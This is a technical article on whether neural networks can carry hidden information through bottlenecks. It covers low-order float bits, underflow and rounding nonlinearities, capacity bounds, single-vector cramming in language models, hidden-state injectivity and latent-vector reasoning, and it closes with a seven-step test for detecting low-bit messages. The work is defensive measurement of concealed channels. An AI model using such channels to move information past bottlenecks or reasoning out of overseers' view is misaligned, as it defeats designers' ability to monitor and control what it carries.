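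The network trained with backpropagation only matched a linear classifier, so the experiment does not show that backpropagation exploits underflow. Foerster judged that training a network to use the dead zone by backpropagation would be "difficult or impossible", but reports no attempt. It may be possible, because although backpropagation ignores the flushing when computing derivatives, it evaluates them at the stored activations, which already contain the zeros. Running it on the scaled network would amount to using a *straight-through estimator*, which rounds in the forward computation and treats the rounding as the identity when computing gradients. Engineers use this method to train networks with rounded values, and it often works.

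Foerster also moved the network to this scale by hand. A network with ordinary weights would have to shrink its activations by about 38 orders of magnitude to reach it, and the loss does not reward the first 37. The result is good evidence that training can use underflow once a designer has set the network to this scale, but very weak evidence that training would ever get there on its own.

### Ordinary rounding, five hundred times over

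Unlike underflow, rounding occurs at every scale. Tom Murphy's "GradIEEEnt half decent", in *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, builds activation functions out of float16 rounding errors. SIGBOVIK is a conference for joke papers, and this one is full of jokes, but Murphy trained real networks on standard data, and his comparison is in some ways more careful than OpenAI's.

His main function, grad1, multiplies its input five hundred times by 1 − 1/2048, the largest float16 number below 1. It then multiplies the result by 1.3232421875, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1 in float16. In exact arithmetic, grad1 is the straight line 1.036535x.

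In float16, multiplying a normal number by 1 − 1/2048 always gives the next representable number down. A normal number is m times the local spacing, with m between 1024 and 2047, so the multiplication subtracts m/2048 of a spacing. That is at least half a spacing and less than a whole one, so the result rounds down to the next number. (At m = 1024 the spacing below is half as wide, and the exact result is itself the next number down.) Five hundred multiplications therefore move the input down by 500 places. Starting from 1, where each place is 1/2048, this gives 0.755859375, exactly the value Murphy reports. Exact arithmetic would give 0.783.

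The spacing halves below each power of two, so the distance covered by 500 places depends on the starting point. Inputs between about 0.744 and 1 stay above 0.5 and all lose 0.244, which gives the function a slope of 1 before rescaling. Inputs between 0.5 and 0.744 drop below 0.5 and finish in steps of half the size, which gives a slope of ½. The pattern repeats between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on for smaller inputs. After rescaling, the slope alternates between about 1.32 and 0.66. Each multiplication has an error of at most half a spacing, but at an input of 0.744 the errors add up to about 170 spacings.

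Gradient descent needs a derivative for grad1, but the literal one is useless because, at a fine enough scale, every function on float16 numbers is a staircase, with a slope of zero except at the jumps. Float16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so Murphy computed grad1 for all of them, worked out the slope from the table and smoothed it with a low-pass filter, which removes the staircase but keeps the alternation between the two larger slopes. During training, the software looked up this smoothed slope for each activation. It rounded to float16 after every operation in the forward computation and used float32 for everything else, because training entirely in float16 had worked badly. Backpropagation could use the rounding errors of grad1 only because Murphy had built them into the derivative.

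He also tested a much simpler function, plus64, which adds 64 and then subtracts it. The addition rounds positive activations below 1 to multiples of 1/16 and negative ones above −1 to multiples of 1/32, which leaves 49 possible values from −1 to 1. (Murphy gives 25, which is the count for a constant of 128.) He took the function's derivative to be 1, as it would be in exact arithmetic.

For each task, Murphy trained the same architecture from the same starting weights with each activation function. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were trained to predict the correct label for each image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories. The chess network estimates how good a position is, and its accuracy is the share of positions in which it gives the same answer as the chess program Stockfish about who is winning. The "flattened" rows give the result after Murphy replaced the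 trained network with the single linear layer that it would equal in exact arithmetic.

| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (an ordinary nonlinear function) | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
| grad1, flattened | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |
| plus64 | 82.66% | 43.60% | 75.41% |
| plus64, flattened | 82.01% | 32.76% | 75.78% |
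| Identity (no activation function) | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| Identity, flattened | 81.98% | 41.04% | 75.98% |

With grad1, the network clearly computed something nonlinear. Its 97.29% accuracy on MNIST is well above what a linear classifier can reach. The identity network is a weak baseline there, ten points below that linear limit, perhaps because Murphy's output layer and training settings suit the task poorly. On chess, grad1 did slightly better than every conventional function he tried.

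The drop to 39.19% accuracy after flattening is weaker evidence than it appears because some of the loss comes from a mismatch in scale, as Murphy himself points out. Flattening uses the paper slope of 1.036535, but grad1's true ratio of output to input lies between about 0.89 and 1. Each flattened layer therefore produces values 4% to 17% too large, and these errors multiply through the network's four hidden layers. A straight line fitted to the function's real output would have made a fairer comparison.

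For concerns about ordinary training, plus64 is the more informative case. It is a straight-through estimator, meaning that the forward computation rounds but the derivative omits the rounding. It is therefore the closest available test of whether backpropagation can train a network to use such rounding. Its large steps make the rounding easier to use, since 1/16 is 128 times the float16 spacing just below 1.

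The differences from the identity network were small: a gain of 0.7 points on MNIST, a gain of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 0.6 points on chess. All the figures appear to come from single runs. If each image dataset had its standard 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone could produce a difference of about half a point on MNIST, so the gain there may be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 gain is too large to explain that way, but a different random start might have changed it.

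Murphy writes that flattening made plus64 worse in every case, and concludes that the network was taking advantage of the rounding. But in his chess results, the flattened version scored slightly higher, 75.78% against 75.41%, and had a slightly lower error. On CIFAR-10, flattening did cause a large drop, from 43.60% to 32.76%. However, this left the flattened network far below the identity network, which never had any coarse rounding. The weights had evidently adapted to the rounding and worked badly without it, even though the rounding had improved the result by only 2.5 points. A large loss when the rounding is removed shows that a network depends on it, but is little evidence of how much the network gained from it.

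The identity network provides a further test, which Murphy mentions only in passing. He also ran it with float16 rounding after every operation, and trained it by ordinary backpropagation with no correction for the rounding. If the network had learned to use ordinary rounding errors, flattening should have reduced its accuracy. Flattening changed accuracy by 0.02 points on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, or two or three images in 10,000, and accuracy rose on one dataset and fell on the other. Murphy takes the discrepancy as a hint that deep networks may use rounding internally, but it is better evidence that rounding altered a few borderline answers and contributed nothing measurable. The result may not carry over to large models, because these networks were small and Murphy trained them with his own software, which he describes as much worse than the mainstream packages.

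### What addition and multiplication can represent

A chain of additions of constants and multiplications by positive constants can bend a line or turn it into steps, but it can never make a larger input give a smaller output, because rounding preserves order. Using the input twice removes this restriction. Murphy's example is

x − 4096 − x + 4096,

which is zero on paper. In float16, with x = −1.5, the first subtraction gives −4097.5, which rounds to −4096, since the spacing there is 4. Subtracting x gives −4094.5, which rounds to −4094, and adding 4096 leaves 2. For x = −1 and for x = −3, the same steps give 0. The expression produces a pulse, and sums of pulses can imitate almost any shape. Murphy searched by computer for such sums and found one that approximates x², at a cost of 112,204 linear operations.

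Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, for nearly every common activation function and any target function from a list of numbers to a number, there is a network that returns exactly the target's values, rounded to a floating-point format, for every floating-point input between −1 and 1. Classical universal approximation theorems guarantee only an approximation, and they fail for purely linear networks. The new theorem holds even when the activation function is the identity, because the layers themselves round.

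The proof first uses rounding error to map all inputs up to some threshold z to one value and all inputs above z to another, much as adding 1024 did in the exclusive-or example. It then combines thresholds to build a detector for any box-shaped region of inputs, and combines boxes to build a detector for any set of inputs. The last layer adds the contributions from these detectors so that the sum equals the required output.

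Hwang and colleagues prove as a corollary that a program consisting only of floating-point additions, multiplications and constants, with no branches or loops, can reproduce any floating-point program that always halts, as long as the inputs are finite. The proof relies on linear networks, so the program only needs to multiply by fixed constants. In principle, therefore, restricting a receiver to linear layers does not limit what it can decode. The theorem covers every function of the inputs, including those that depend only on the last bit of one number.

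In practice, linearity still restricts a receiver a good deal, because a network can represent functions that training can't find. The theorem doesn't cover training, and the network in its proof is essentially a lookup table. Float16 has 30,721 numbers between −1 and 1, so an image of 784 pixels can take more than 10³⁵⁰⁰ forms, and no computer could store a table over sets of such images. Murphy's results better indicate what a network of realistic size can achieve with rounding, and he had to supply both the function and its derivative.

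The 2025 theorem also assumes that the processor adds numbers from left to right, whereas graphics processors add them in an order that depends on the hardware. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders and Inexact Activation Implementations*. They show that a suitable network exists for any fixed order of summation, even if the activation functions are off by a few units in the last digit, as they are in real software. The functions they list include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU, but not the identity, so the extension can't be assumed to cover purely linear networks.

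A network may not compute the same function if the order of its arithmetic operations changes. One that relies on particular rounding errors may depend on a specific machine as much as a message hidden in the lowest-order bits does.

Park and colleagues also identify a condition that any fully general network must meet. For each pair of different inputs, some choice of first-layer weights must give them different outputs after the activation function. If the first layer always merges two inputs, later layers cannot separate them. Correctly rounded cosine fails this condition in various formats, so networks built on it cannot represent every function. The familiar activation functions meet it, so their networks can in principle distinguish two inputs that differ only in the last bit.

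### Integer networks that rely on clipping

The OpenAI post ended with a proposal to extend its method to recurrent networks and language modelling. Eight years later, Sarkar and colleagues, including Foerster as a senior author, did something close to that. They developed EGGROLL, a form of evolution strategies efficient enough for large networks, and used it to train a recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers. The model has six layers of 256 units and predicts text one character at a time.

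The model has no explicit activation functions. An 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, and the model's operations clip anything outside that range to the nearest limit, so a sum of 150 becomes 127. Sarkar and colleagues say this clipping is the only nonlinearity the model relies on. Like Foerster's earlier network, the model therefore gets its nonlinearity from a property of its number format.

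But clipping happens at the opposite end of the range from underflow. It flattens the largest values, leaves small ones unchanged, and has nothing to do with rounding or low-order bits. It is also much less hidden. Ordinary integer arithmetic wraps around when a result is too large, so a programmer has to add clipping explicitly, and anyone can find it by reading the code, whereas a compiler setting for flushing can't be found that way.

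With a population of 1,048,576 random variations per update, the integer model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reached 3.58 with the same depth, width and amount of data per step. It was trained in float32 with ordinary backpropagation. The integer model needed about 180 times as much processor time. The result shows that a language model can learn with a nonlinearity of this kind, but that evolution strategies need very large populations to train it. With only two variations per update, the results were much worse. The comparison does not isolate the contribution of clipping, because the two models differ in architecture, number format and training method.

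In another experiment in the same paper, Sarkar and colleagues rounded the weights of a language model with seven billion parameters to 8-bit integers, after which it could not solve any of the school-level mathematics problems they tested. They then used EGGROLL to adjust the rounded model until its predictions matched the original's more closely, and it could again solve some of the problems. Evolution strategies can thus train a model of this size with the effects of rounding included in every measurement. Here, though, rounding damaged the model and training had to compensate, while the model's ordinary activation functions still supplied the nonlinearity.

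## Counting how much a bottleneck can carry

A hidden channel cannot carry more information than the bottleneck holds, whichever digits it uses. A designer can usually calculate this limit in a line or two of arithmetic, and it is often thousands of times larger than expected. The usable capacity can be much smaller. In the best-measured case, a language model could read about 7% of the maximum.

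### The state count

If a bottleneck consists of n numbers and each can take L different values, it has Lⁿ possible states. Two messages that produce the same state look identical to the receiver, so the bottleneck can distinguish at most Lⁿ messages. That makes its capacity at most

n log₂ L bits.

The limit holds for every sender, receiver and code.

| Bottleneck | Numbers | Values per number | Limit in bits |
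|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no concepts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two float32 probabilities | 2 | 1.07 billion | 60 |
| One text token | 1 | 150,000 | 17 |
| A vector of 4,096 bfloat16 numbers | 4,096 | about 65,300 | about 65,500 |
| A 256 × 256 colour image, 8 bits per value | 196,608 | 256 | about 1.57 million |

A *token* is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. The figure of 17 bits per token, for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, comes from *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a paper on how much an AI agent's memory must hold. The vector in the fourth row is as wide as the *hidden state* (the list of activations at one position in the text) of the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B. That vector can hold about 3,800 tokens.

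If a sender may change each brightness value in the image by at most three levels, about the amplitude of the CycleGAN signal, each value has seven options and the image can carry about 550,000 hidden bits. Removing low-order bits reduces capacity slowly. After losing the last bit of each of its 4,096 numbers, the vector can still carry more than 61,000 bits.

The count must also include everything the receiver gets. If a message can have any length up to B tokens, its length carries information too, so *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* allows (B + 1) log₂ |V| bits for the whole message, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

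All this requires L to be finite, and a number format makes it finite. Mathematical descriptions of neural networks, however, usually treat activations as real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. A single real number could hold the text of every book ever written, using a few digits for each letter, so squeezing an image into four real numbers would not limit how much information they could carry.

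The formula counts every value the format can represent, whether or not a receiver can tell them apart. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, count only the values that can be distinguished. They compress the search results an AI agent receives into a few vectors, which the agent reads in place of the text. They put the capacity of m vectors at m·d·log₂ B, where d is the number of coordinates that have an effect and B is the number of distinguishable values of each. By this formula, a vector can carry more than a token once 18 of its coordinates have two distinguishable values each.

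### Adding noise to the count

Random noise gives "distinguishable" an exact meaning, even for real numbers. Suppose the sender writes n numbers and the designer adds noise to each before the receiver sees them. Let P be the signal power (the average square of the numbers sent) and N the noise power (the average square of the noise).

The n numbers are a point in n-dimensional space. For large n, the noise moves this point by a distance very close to √(nN), so the received point lies near the surface of a small ball around the point sent. Because signal and noise are independent, their powers add, and nearly all received points lie in a large ball of radius √(n(P + N)). The receiver can reliably tell messages apart only if their small balls hardly overlap. The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so the large ball has room for about

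(√(n(P + N)) / √(nN))ⁿ = (1 + P/N)^(n/2)

small ones. The logarithm of this number is the capacity:

C = (n/2) log₂(1 + P/N).

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that suitable codes come as close to this limit as one likes and that none can exceed it.

The formula assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the signal, independent from one number to the next, and unknown to the receiver. Noise with the same power but a different distribution leaves at least as much capacity. The formula also assumes a fixed P, but a network that can scale up its activations can raise P without limit. Approaching the limit with almost no errors requires long codes. But C also bounds the mutual information in a single use of the bottleneck, so it covers receivers that only improve their guesses, such as the label predictors that read concept probabilities.

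When the noise is as strong as the signal, P/N is 1, so for 4,096 numbers C is 2,048 bits. Each number carries half a bit, but together they carry as much as 119 tokens. When the noise is weak, halving its amplitude adds one bit per number, as an extra binary digit would.

Designers can use the formula in reverse to choose a noise level. *GRIP* (2026), a design for step-by-step reasoning with a language model, passes a verified piece of text through four numbers with a noise power of 1. It normalises the signal to a power of about 1 and gives the capacity as roughly 2 to 4 bits per step. At that signal power the formula gives 2 bits, and reaching 4 would require a signal power of 3. The part of the system that reads the four numbers also receives the question and the earlier reasoning steps at full width, so the 2-bit limit applies only to what arrives through the noisy path.

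### How much of a vector a language model can read

Usable capacity depends on the receiver, and the best measurements come from language models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for a single input vector that would make a model reproduce a whole passage. They froze the model's weights and put a separate adjustable vector in front of each passage. They then adjusted the vector with up to 5,000 steps of gradient descent to raise the probability that the model gave to each token. A length counted as a success if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

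Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of 1,568 tokens from books. The model can predict many of a book's tokens without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured the *information gain*, the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the passage. They also tested sequences of random words, which a model can hardly predict. The longest that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce was 792 tokens, but the information gain was nearly the same as for books.

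| Model | Numbers in the vector | State count at 16 bits each | Gain on books (share of count) | Gain on random words (share of count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 bits | 396 bits (3.2%) | 501 bits (4.1%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 793 bits (2.4%) | 1,108 bits (3.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 2,120 bits (6.5%) | 2,265 bits (6.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 4,866 bits (7.4%) | 4,541 bits (6.9%) |

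Each share in the table is the gain in bits divided by the state count. The paper's own measure, "capacity utilization", gives a higher figure, about 28% for Llama-3.1-8B on books. It divides the number of extra tokens that the vector helped the model get right (1,094) by the number that would fit at 17 bits each (3,862). But a token of ordinary prose carries far less than 17 bits, because some tokens are much more common than others and context makes many predictable. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) draws the same distinction between a token's nominal capacity and the entropy it carries in real text. Bits are therefore the fairer unit, though gains are only roughly comparable between models with different vocabularies.

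A gain of 4,866 bits is about 1.2 bits for each of the 4,096 numbers. That is much less than the seven bits a bfloat16 significand stores, so the model could have achieved this gain without using the low-order bits. The experiment doesn't show whether it used them, because it measured how much information the vector held, not which bits held it.

Part of the shortfall arises because many different vectors can encode the same passage, which leaves fewer vectors for other passages. When the researchers repeated the search for one passage from different starting points, they found vectors that were far apart but all worked. Vectors on the line between two of them produced errors.

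Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a flaw in the 99% criterion. The test showed the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to generate 1,568 tokens on its own, its accuracy fell from 99.96% to an average of 40%, because one early mistake disrupts everything that follows. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the passage one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer find a vector that reproduced it perfectly. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens and a gain of 4,391 bits, or 6.7% of the state count. The correction matters for using such vectors but hardly changes the capacity estimate.

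Tarasov and colleagues also varied the network that reads the vector. They cut a model down to its first few layers, briefly retrained it, and measured how many tokens it could recover from one vector. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 97 with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. The vector had the same number of possible states throughout, so how much it could usefully carry depended heavily on the network that read it. They say the number of recovered tokens rises with depth in every family of models, although SmolLM2-1.7B recovered 455 with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.

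Vectors this full make the model worse at other tasks. On a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, putting such a vector in front of the original text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%. A hidden message this dense would probably damage a bottleneck's visible function, and someone might notice.

These figures may be too high for a real system, because the search ran for thousands of steps on each passage, whereas a trained sender has to produce its message in one pass. Kuratov and colleagues report that trained encoders seldom get more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. The figures could also be too low, because the receiver was frozen and could not learn the code. In a system like CycleGAN, the sender and receiver adapt to each other.

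A trained sender can still pass on much of what matters when the exact wording is unimportant. Liu and colleagues trained a compressor by sending gradients through a frozen agent, aiming to keep the agent's next action unchanged. The agent used 70% to 89% fewer tokens, and its answers improved.

Extra precision need not add much usable capacity either. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), training in float32 instead of bfloat16 raised the information stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

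### Hidden states that never quite coincide

The rest of the information can still be present when usable capacity is low. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in exact arithmetic, a standard language model almost never gives two different texts the same hidden state. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers models with real-analytic activation functions (a strict kind of smoothness) whose weights are initialized randomly from a continuous distribution. After any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, all prompts up to the model's maximum length have different hidden states at their last token, with probability one.

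The proof compares two different prompts at a time. The squared distance between their hidden states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate any two prompts. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Training preserves this property because a gradient step cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with none.

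This argument gives no minimum distance and does not strictly apply to computers. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that real training moves the weights on a finite grid, where the proof's assumptions fail. The state count shows that the conclusion also fails if prompts are long enough. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 Llama tokens than states of 4,096 bfloat16 numbers, so some of those prompts must share a state. Nearly all prompts in that count are gibberish, however. For text with roughly 3 bits per token, like the book passages above, the possible prompts would outnumber the states only after about 21,000 tokens.

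Nikolaou and colleagues then searched real models for collisions, which they defined as two hidden states less than 0.000001 apart. They took 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code and compared the hidden states of every pair, about five billion in all. In another test, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, which gave 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B. They found no collisions in either test.

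The smallest distance for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 in the last layer. If the first-layer distance were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each would differ by about 0.000016. For activations around 0.01, this difference is nearly 17,000 float32 spacings but only about a quarter of a bfloat16 spacing. Even the closest pair therefore differed by much more than the last bits of float32, but bfloat16 could represent the difference only if it were concentrated in fewer coordinates.

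Other tests used lower precision. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and again found no collisions, but rounding the weights does not round the hidden states. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states. He ran the models in bfloat16 on samples from a collection of 100,000 texts and counted two states as equal only if every bit matched. No two states matched in bfloat16, or after rounding each coordinate to 256 evenly spaced levels. With 16 levels, a modest number matched in the deepest layers.

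These searches covered billions of pairs, but they set only a low minimum on capacity. If hidden states were random draws from M equally likely values, five billion pairs would probably contain a match unless M were also in the billions, and about 32 bits are enough to represent that many values. The tests rule out severe loss of information, but they are compatible with any usable capacity from a few dozen bits up to the full state count.

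Distinct states are also useless to a receiver that cannot decode them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) considers a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues give a procedure that recovers a prompt from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until the model produces the observed hidden state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. However, it needs the hidden states at all positions, while the theorem concerns only the last one. It also tolerates errors in the observed states if they are smaller than half the smallest gap between the states that different next tokens would produce.

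Designers can't assume that a layer removes information just because it is nonlinear. Differences between its inputs usually persist at a smaller size unless rounding removes them or noise covers them.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Greater nominal capacity is now cited as an advantage of models that reason without writing. A language model normally ends each step by choosing a token, which it then reads back as text, so at most about 17 bits pass to the next step along that route. A method named Coconut feeds the hidden state back instead. For a vector of 4,096 bfloat16 numbers, this raises the limit to 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) lists greater representational capacity among the method's advantages, along with the ability to hold several lines of reasoning in one vector.

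It is much less clear whether such models use this capacity. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines a model that reasons about chess in this way, questions the common view that it uses the vectors as a scratchpad, and argues that the trained weights matter more. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) points out that good answers are not enough to show that the vectors work as intended, because a model may reach an answer without using them. Researchers need to know whether the vectors do anything before a count of their bits means much.

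*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much a layer can carry in ordinary language models by estimating the entropy of its hidden states. The entropy rises as the model reads more text and then levels off, which happens later in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which the layer discards or distorts information. The plateau can be consistent with injectivity, because distinct states can lie too close together for a coarse estimate to separate. It may also partly reflect the limits of the binary code used for the estimate.

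### Why the last digits are hard to read

The last digits make up a large part of the state count, but a network has to overcome several obstacles to read them. The first is gain, since the receiver in the four-bit example multiplies any error in its input by 2²⁴, along with the message. If it subtracts 0.7501 instead of 0.75, its output is wrong by about 1,700, while the message only ranges from 0 to 15. The network can't read the message until the learned constant is right to the last digit.

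This makes the loss extremely steep in one direction and almost flat in another. If the receiver computes g(z − c), with both g and c learned, and the loss is ½(g(z − c) − k)², then the second derivative with respect to c is g², which is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ at the solution. Plain gradient descent overshoots by more at each step if its step size exceeds 2 divided by this number, which is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The second derivative with respect to g is (z − c)², on average about 3 × 10⁻¹³. With a step size small enough for c, each step would correct only about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the error in g.

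Adam, the most widely used training method, rescales each derivative and so avoids the worst of this imbalance. But it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at a typical rate of 0.001, c would jump by about 17,000 spacings. The rate would have to fall to about 10⁻⁷ before c could settle on the right value.

Tarasov and colleagues saw something similar on a much coarser scale. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of input vectors, the region that reproduced a passage almost perfectly shrank as the passage grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens, so training has to place a vector more precisely when it encodes more text.

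The receiver can read the hidden bits more easily if the visible content is the same in every coordinate of a vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the visible content without any learned constant, then divides by their standard deviation, which amplifies what is left. By default, PyTorch adds 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root, so the gain is at most about 316. Three such steps could have a combined gain above 2²⁴, but only if each one again removed a large visible part.

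The other obstacle is rounding inside the receiver. A typical unit adds up thousands of products, and the processor rounds after every addition. Suppose a float32 unit adds 4,096 terms and the running total stays between 1 and 2, where the spacing is 2⁻²³. Each rounding error is typically about 0.29 of a spacing. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms and reaches about 18 spacings, or 37 of the 2⁻²⁴ steps that carry the message. That is more than twice the range of a four-bit message in one coordinate, which spans only 15 steps, so the message is lost. A sender that computes its output in the same way has the same difficulty setting the last digits accurately.

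The sender could spread its message over all the coordinates. The last four digits of 4,096 numbers hold 16,384 bits by the state count. Their signal power is about 21 in units of squared steps, and the noise power is 37², or about 1,370. If the layer preserves the signal's power and has 4,096 outputs, the Gaussian formula gives a limit of about 46 bits.

However, this estimate depends a lot on how the software adds the terms. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, the typical error falls to about two steps, and the same formula gives about 5,400 bits. Graphics processors add in blocks, so their typical error is between the two. Rounding errors on a given machine are also repeatable rather than truly random, but they vary too irregularly with the input for a receiver to predict them easily.

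For bfloat16, most of these obstacles are much smaller. Between 0.5 and 1, the last bit of a bfloat16 number is worth 2⁻⁸, so a gain of 256 is enough to read it. Bfloat16 hardware usually adds the products in float32, whose rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than that bit. A message in the last bit of a bfloat16 bottleneck is therefore about as easy to learn as any other signal of amplitude 0.004.

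## Testing whether a network uses its low-order bits

The seven tests below can usually show whether a particular trained network uses its low-order bits. Estimates of gain and rounding error show only how hard those bits are to read. Most of the studies described so far used one or two of the tests. A tester needs access to the stored bits of the bottleneck. In PyTorch, `view(torch.int32)` reinterprets a float32 tensor as integers, so bit masks can clear, randomise or swap any of its bits.

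### The procedure

1. Record how well the receiver performs at full precision, both on its intended task and on the information that the bottleneck should block. Then give it bottleneck values that belong to other, randomly chosen inputs, which shows how well it can guess without a message. If the two scores for the blocked information are equal, the receiver isn't reading a message, though the bottleneck may still contain one.

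2. Round the bottleneck to fewer and fewer stored digits and plot both scores. If the blocked information disappears when a float32 number loses its last few digits, suspect a last-bit message. If it lasts until ten or so digits remain, it is a small signal. Then plot a second curve, retraining the receiver at each precision. If the retrained receiver succeeds where the original fails, the remaining digits still contain the information and the rounding only upset the original receiver.

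3. Keep the upper digits and replace the lower ones with random digits. Rounding always leaves zeros in the lower places, which a receiver may happen to handle well or badly, whereas random digits cover everything it could encounter. If the score doesn't change, the receiver doesn't need those digits. If it falls, the receiver responds to them, which is not yet evidence of a message. The noise curve for CycleGAN came from a test of this kind.

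4. Combine the upper digits from one input with the lower digits from another, choosing pairs that differ in the blocked information. If the receiver's answer fits the input that supplied the lower digits, those digits carry a message and the receiver reads it. No other step gives such direct evidence. If the answer fits the input that supplied the upper digits, the information is there. If it fits neither, the receiver may be fragile, or the code may depend on upper and lower digits together, as CycleGAN's code depended on the visible map. Repeating the test on pairs with the same visible content helps to tell these apart.

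5. Train a new decoder to predict the blocked information from the lower digits alone, giving it each digit as a separate 0 or 1 so that it doesn't need an enormous gain. Train an identical decoder on randomly shuffled labels as a control. The control's score on unseen examples shows how much the decoder can achieve through unequal label frequencies or a faulty split of the data. If the real decoder does clearly better, the digits contain the information, whether or not the receiver uses it.

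6. If part of the network is linear on paper, multiply its matrices together in float64 and compare the resulting single layer with the original. If the two agree except on a few borderline inputs, rounding does no useful computation. If they disagree, the network depends on rounding but may have gained little from it, as Murphy's flattened networks showed. Training a comparison network without the rounding measures the gain.

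7. Repeat the measurements in float64 and on a second type of processor. Between 0.5 and 1, float64 numbers are about 537 million times closer together than float32 numbers. A message that the sender writes by formula, such as v + k × 2⁻²⁴, survives the change, but computation that relies on float32 rounding or underflow stops working. On the second processor, run the float32 system and compare the bottleneck digit by digit. Digits that change between machines can carry a message that works on both only if the sender adds a lot of redundancy.

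### An invented example

The networks and scores in this example are invented. The bottleneck is one float32 number z between 0.5 and 1. Its visible content v is one of the eight multiples of 1/16 from 0.5 to 0.9375. The designer wants to stop z from also carrying a secret integer k, which ranges from 0 to 15. Three networks recover k every time when z is kept at full precision, while guessing would succeed 6% of the time.

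- The small-signal network writes z = v + k × 2⁻¹¹. The secret changes z by at most 0.0073 and occupies the seventh to tenth stored digits.
- The last-bit network writes z = v + k × 2⁻²⁴, which puts the secret in the last four of the 23 stored digits.
- The fragile network writes z = v + k × 2⁻¹¹ + r × 2⁻²⁴. Here r is a leftover from 0 to 15 that depends on v and k in a fixed but irregular way, as a rounding error might. The receiver reads k from the coarser digits, then adds any difference between the r it receives and the r it has learned to expect, counting from 0 again after 15. At full precision this difference is always zero.

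The table gives the share of correct answers, except in the last two rows, which show how often the answer matches each of the two inputs in a swap.

| Test | Small signal | Last-bit message | Fragile receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounded to 22 stored digits | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Rounded to 19 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Rounded to 10, as in float16 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
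| Rounded to 10, receiver retrained | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Rounded to 7, as in bfloat16 | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Last four digits randomised | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Swap: matches the source of the upper 19 digits | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| Swap: matches the source of the last four digits | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Rounding without retraining can't distinguish the last-bit network from the fragile network, and neither can randomising the last four digits. The swap can, because only the last-bit network gives the answer that matches the last four digits. A designer who cast the fragile network's bottleneck to float16 would see the receiver fail and might think the channel was closed, but a retrained receiver would recover every secret.

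A new decoder given only the last four digits recovers every secret from the last-bit network and none from the small-signal network. It also beats random guessing on the fragile network. If each value of r goes with eight of the 128 combinations of v and k, the best guess from r alone is right at least one time in eight, twice the rate of random guessing. The digits therefore contain some information about k, even though the receiver doesn't take k from them.

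### False alarms and missed messages

Cutting a number at a fixed digit doesn't always separate coarse differences from fine ones. For example, moving from 0.75 to the next lower representable number changes the stored significand from a 1 followed by 22 zeros to a 0 followed by 22 ones. All 23 digits change, so a message carried by very small differences can show up in the upper digits. To avoid this, a tester can round each number to the coarser format, subtract the rounded value from the original, and randomise or exchange the remainders instead of the digits.

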